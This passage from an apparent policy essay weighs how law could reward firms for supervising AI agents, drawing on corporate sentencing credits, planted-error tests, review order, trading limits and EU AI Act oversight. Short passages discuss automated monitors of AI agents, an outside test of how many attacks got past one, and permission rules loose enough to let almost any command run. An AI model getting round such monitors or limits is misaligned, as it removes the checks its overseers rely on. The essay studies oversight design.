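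To apply the two fines, a court has to decide whether a firm monitored well enough. Arlen and Kraakman also consider a simpler rule under which the fine depends only on the harm and the chance of discovery. One of their objections is that employees may not believe a firm's promise to monitor them, in which case monitoring won't deter them. But monitoring doesn't deter software. Reviewing a refund agent helps because someone stops or fixes its errors, and the firm gains from that whether or not anyone believes its promise to monitor. The simpler rule may therefore suit AI agents better than employees. It would still give a firm little reason to report a violation it had found, and judges would have to estimate the chance of discovery from only the cases that were discovered.

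### The credit in American sentencing

Federal judges have had guidelines of this general kind for organizations since 1991. Judges multiply a base fine by a number that reflects how culpable the organization was, and an effective compliance program reduces that number. To have an effective program, the organization must "exercise due diligence to prevent and detect criminal conduct" and promote a suitable culture, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Remedying Harm from Criminal Conduct, and Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2005). A program can count as effective even if it failed to prevent the crime before the court.

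Arlen and Kraakman approved of the approach but objected that the guidelines based the reductions on the firm's size and the wrongdoer's seniority, when they should depend on how much monitoring raised the chance of discovery. A large firm that reported a crime, cooperated and accepted responsibility might have its fine cut by half. That made reporting worthwhile only if the authorities had at least an even chance of discovering the crime themselves.

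*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), a report by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, found that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced since fiscal year 1992 had earned the credit for an effective compliance program. Almost 90 percent had no compliance program at all. The Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* reports that in fiscal year 2025, one of the 36 organizations it counted had an effective program, and none had reported its own offense.

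These figures can't show whether the credit makes firms supervise, because they cover only firms that were sentenced. A firm with a good program may commit fewer crimes, and prosecutors may settle with it before the case reaches a judge. Garrett and Mitchell describe this leniency as an informal compliance defense. But prosecutors also consider other factors, such as the seriousness of the violation and the firm's ability to pay, so a manager can't easily predict how much a good program will help.

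### Buying the appearance of supervision

Firms may spend money on whatever earns the credit, whether or not it prevents harm. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that firms can easily imitate the outward signs of an effective compliance program, and that courts and regulators have trouble telling the imitation from an effective program. *Organizational Misconduct* says that courts and agencies typically judge a firm's care by whether it had compliance structures in place.

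In American employment law, for example, employers can sometimes avoid liability for harassment by a supervisor if they took reasonable care to prevent it and the employee unreasonably failed to use the company's complaint procedure. Krawiec describes an appeals court that ruled for an employer with a written policy, a two-hour training session and a complaint procedure the employee hadn't used. A purchasing firm could assemble similar evidence from a policy on AI agents, a training certificate and 1,000 approvals a month.

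By 2003 Krawiec had found only three large studies that tested whether programs like those in the sentencing guidelines reduced violations, and none found that they did. In the most recent, companies whose programs had more of the recommended features had more willful and repeated workplace safety violations. The researchers suggested that management might be using the programs for show. Another explanation is that companies adopted the programs after getting into trouble. In a separate study, 57 employees at four Canadian companies overwhelmingly said that their employer's ethics code hadn't changed their behavior.

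This evidence is old and doesn't cover software, but it shows that lawmakers gave credit for compliance programs without good evidence that the programs worked. Lawmakers could make the same mistake if they give credit for supervising AI agents.

Firms have reasons not to find out whether their compliance programs work. Garrett and Mitchell looked at the public websites of the 100 largest American companies on Fortune's list. Almost all described an extensive compliance program, but few disclosed any systematic effort to assess its effects. A test can show that a program doesn't work, and opponents can use the result in court. The staff who designed the program may also not want to learn that it failed. Garrett and Mitchell quote a published legal questionnaire that includes instructions not to prepare written notes or pass the questionnaire around the office.

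### Planting wrong orders

Airports face a similar problem with baggage screeners, since nearly every bag is harmless and a screener who waves them all through is usually right. X-ray machines can therefore insert pictures of guns or bombs into the images of real bags. If the screener misses one, the machine reveals that it was a test. These tests let the airport measure the detection rate and give the screener some practice.

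Garrett and Mitchell suggest that banks submit fake suspicious transactions to see whether employees report them. A purchasing firm could similarly mix orders with known errors into the clerk's list and count how many the clerk stops, along with any false alarms. Its software would have to block any planted order that the clerk approved, because otherwise the supplier would receive an order that is legally the firm's own.

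Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was in effect such a test, but few firms could match its number of testers. If a firm planted 20 wrong orders in a month and the clerk caught 16, the clerk's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. After five months at the same rate, the range would be about 71 to 87 percent. Checking every order pays only if the clerk catches more than 75 percent of the wrong ones, so the firm still couldn't be sure that it did.

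Planted errors also change the detection rate they are used to measure. Adding 20 to the 10 real ones triples the number of wrong orders the clerk sees, and people find errors more easily when errors are common. This may be a benefit, but the measured rate would then apply only as long as the firm kept planting errors.

Clerks may learn to recognize the fakes. Garrett and Mitchell describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, handled this problem when it slipped test cases into its analysts' work. An analyst who correctly guessed that a case was a test got a Starbucks card, and one who guessed wrong paid the head of the laboratory a dollar. The laboratory soon learned what was giving the tests away, and its testing program came into wide use.

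A firm that wants a credit has an incentive to make its tests too easy. It could plant orders for forty boxes, which are easy to spot, but none with a single wrong digit in the part number. An insurer or outside auditor could prevent this by choosing the errors, preferably from mistakes the agent has made. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automated check in a similar way. After Anthropic strengthened the check against one set of attacks, Apollo tested it again on a set that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12 to 7 percent.

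Even an outside test covers only part of the job. A picture of a gun in a suitcase doesn't test whether screeners search passengers properly. In 2015, American news organizations reported that undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, once with a fake bomb taped to the tester's back. Similarly, planted orders can test how well a clerk compares an order with a request, but not whether anyone would notice that the agent had overlooked a cheaper supplier.

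Planted orders could also let insurers measure a clerk's attention. But if the test showed that the clerk caught only 15 percent of errors, someone injured by the agent could use the result to argue that the firm knew its supervision was poor.

Garrett and Mitchell would require companies to test their compliance programs and report the results confidentially to the government. Neither regulators nor private opponents could use the results against a company, except to enforce the reporting duty, but the company could use them in its own defense. This would remove much of the reason not to test. It would also let a company hide poor results and publish good ones, so a company that asked for a credit should have to disclose the results of all its tests over some period.

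### Judging before seeing the answer

Firms could also make review more effective by having reviewers reach their own answer before seeing the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements and judged how likely defendants were to be guilty. A supposed AI system also assessed each case. Its assessments were correct in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third.

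In the third case, the AI's assessment was wrong. Of the people who judged before seeing it, 66.2 percent were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their judgment. At that stage only 43.2 percent of them gave the right answer, which was not significantly different from the 34.2 percent in the other group.

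Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong verdict, while 67 chose the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt. The effect may be different in purchasing. A clerk looking at an order for forty boxes has no obvious middle option, since a compromise of 22 boxes would not meet anyone's needs.

In this experiment, judging first also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Of those who judged first, 35.1 percent got both cases correct, compared with 63.2 percent of those who saw the AI's assessment first. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, did not find this effect. It did confirm that people judged more accurately before seeing a wrong assessment, and that the advantage disappeared once they had seen it.

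The first judgment is therefore most useful if the reviewer can't revise it. The clerk could read the request and type in the part and quantity before seeing the agent's order. Software would compare the two and send any difference to a second person. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar process for official decisions, in which a person judges first, AI gives a second opinion, and someone else examines any disagreements.

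Anyone claiming a supervision credit could use a timestamp to prove that the clerk's entry came before the agent's answer, but not that the clerk hadn't looked at the agent's order on another screen. Planted errors would still be needed to show that the procedure worked.

### Limits that work without a reviewer

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and old code on that server sent out millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders. Before trading opened, Knight's system had sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. The firm's main monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings and didn't show the firm's position limits, so whoever was watching had to know them.

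Knight was held to nearly all of those trades. It had about as strong a financial reason to supervise its software as any firm could have, yet it lacked a basic control. Bearing the loss is therefore not always enough to make a firm supervise, though the trading firms whose controls worked that year got no news coverage for it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, had adopted a rule on such controls, the market access rule, in 2010. It requires brokers to block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset limits on credit, price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Each broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. The rule didn't prevent Knight's loss either, but it lets the regulator inspect brokers'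 controls before a loss happens.

The purchasing firm could have its software reject orders for more than ten boxes of bearings, orders that duplicate one already on its way, and all orders once the day's total reaches a set amount. If these limits stopped three of the ten wrong orders each month, they would save $1,200 without anyone reading an order. The other seven errors would cost $2,800, less than the $3,000 it costs to check every order, so it would no longer be worth paying even a perfect clerk to read them all.

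Users can more easily prove that they set limits than that they paid attention. An auditor can send a test order for eleven boxes and see whether the software blocks it. But users can set limits so loose that they never stop anything. Anthropic reports that almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and that many of these rules in practice allowed almost any command. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores the broadest rules. It also blocks certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address, unless the user switches the mode off or runs the command personally.

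Credit for limits should therefore depend on how many of the agent's known errors the limits would have stopped. The firm could count these by applying its limits to the past year's wrong orders.

### Human overseers and automated checks

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to rank job applicants or score people for credit. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to override or stop the system, and the design should help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

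These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. Using an agent to order bearings isn't a listed use, so the purchasing firm would have no such duty.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but neither article sets a detection rate. An employer could show that it had appointed a trained recruiter with the power to reject the software's ranking, yet the recruiter might still accept every ranking without reading it. The employer would have better evidence if it tested the recruiter with planted applications containing known errors, as Kupfer and colleagues did in their hiring experiment.

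Both articles refer to oversight by people, so an automated check can help the person overseeing a high-risk system but can't replace that person. A supervision credit for other agents doesn't need that restriction. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did, so if only human review earned the credit, firms would have a reason to pay for the less effective method.

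An automated check may make the same mistakes as the agent, as Kolt warned, and it may not know what the purchasing department needed. Outside tests can reveal some of these weaknesses. A sensible rule would give a firm credit according to how many errors its supervision as a whole stops, and let the firm decide which errors a person should look for.

The reward could also be access to platforms instead of money. Zhang and Xu propose that platforms should have to admit a user's agent if it has a certificate showing that it meets certain requirements, including explicit authorization from the user, records that others can audit, and a way for the user to withdraw permission. A shopper whose agent United Airlines or Amazon now blocks might value access more than a lower fine. But the certificate would mostly describe the agent, and a user could have a certified agent without ever reading its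 records.

### Checking the riskiest orders

The purchasing firm can get much more from the same clerk by choosing which orders to check. Suppose it can identify the 100 riskiest of its 1,000 monthly orders, such as those for a new part, from an unfamiliar supplier or in an unusual quantity. If these contain 60 percent of the errors, six of them are wrong, and at $400 each they would cost the firm $2,400. Checking the 100 orders costs $300, so it saves money if the clerk catches more than 12.5 percent of those errors.

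| Share of errors the clerk catches in the 100 orders | Saved each month | Left after paying $300 for the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 percent | $300 | $0 |
| 13.6 percent, as in Anthropic's experiment | $326 | $26 |
| 39 percent, as with the programmers checking an agent's code | $936 | $636 |
| 80 percent | $1,920 | $1,620 |

The clerk may also do better than before, with far fewer orders to read and six in every 100 of them wrong instead of one. One month of planted errors would show whether a competent clerk catches well over 12.5 percent of them, although five months couldn't show whether the same clerk catches more than 75 percent.

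The value of the checks depends on which orders the firm selects. If the riskiest 100 contained only 30 percent of the errors, the clerk would have to catch 25 percent of those errors for the checks to be worth their cost. If the firm chose no better than at random, the figure would be 75 percent again. The firm can record where its wrong orders turn up, including those it discovers only when someone opens the box, and update its list of risky orders. A new version of the agent may make different mistakes, so an old list may no longer identify the riskiest orders.

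A badly designed credit might require a firm to catch 75 percent of the errors across all its orders. This firm would not qualify, because it leaves 900 orders unread. Even if the clerk caught 80 percent of the errors in the risky orders, the firm would stop only 48 percent of all its errors. Under Arlen and Kraakman's test, a court would instead ask whether further monitoring was worth its cost. Checking the other 900 orders would cost $2,700 and save at most $1,600, so by that test the firm has done enough.

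The main ways of rewarding or requiring supervision differ in how closely their proof is tied to the errors a firm actually stops.

| Rule | What it rewards or requires | What the user must prove | How users can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arlen and Kraakman's two fines | Monitoring and reporting, through a lower fine | That more monitoring would not have been worth its cost | Present monitoring that looks thorough but finds little |
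| U.S. sentencing guidelines | An effective compliance program, through a lower fine | Due diligence and a suitable culture | Buy policies and training that change nothing |
| Credit based on planted errors | A high detection rate with few false alarms | Results of tests that someone else designed | Make the fakes easy, warn the clerk or hide failed tests |
| Credit for judging first | An independent judgment by the reviewer | That the reviewer's entry came before the agent's answer | Look at the answer on another screen |
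| SEC market access rule | Limits that block orders in advance | Working controls, regular reviews and a yearly certificate | Set limits too high to stop anything |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | A suitable design and competent overseers with authority | Appoint an overseer who accepts everything |
| Zhang and Xu's certificate | A safe and accountable agent, through access to platforms | Authorization, audit records and a way to withdraw permission | Certify the agent and never read its records |
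| Notice window | Finding and reporting an error in time | A timely notice, sometimes with evidence of the error | Report a change of mind as a mistake |
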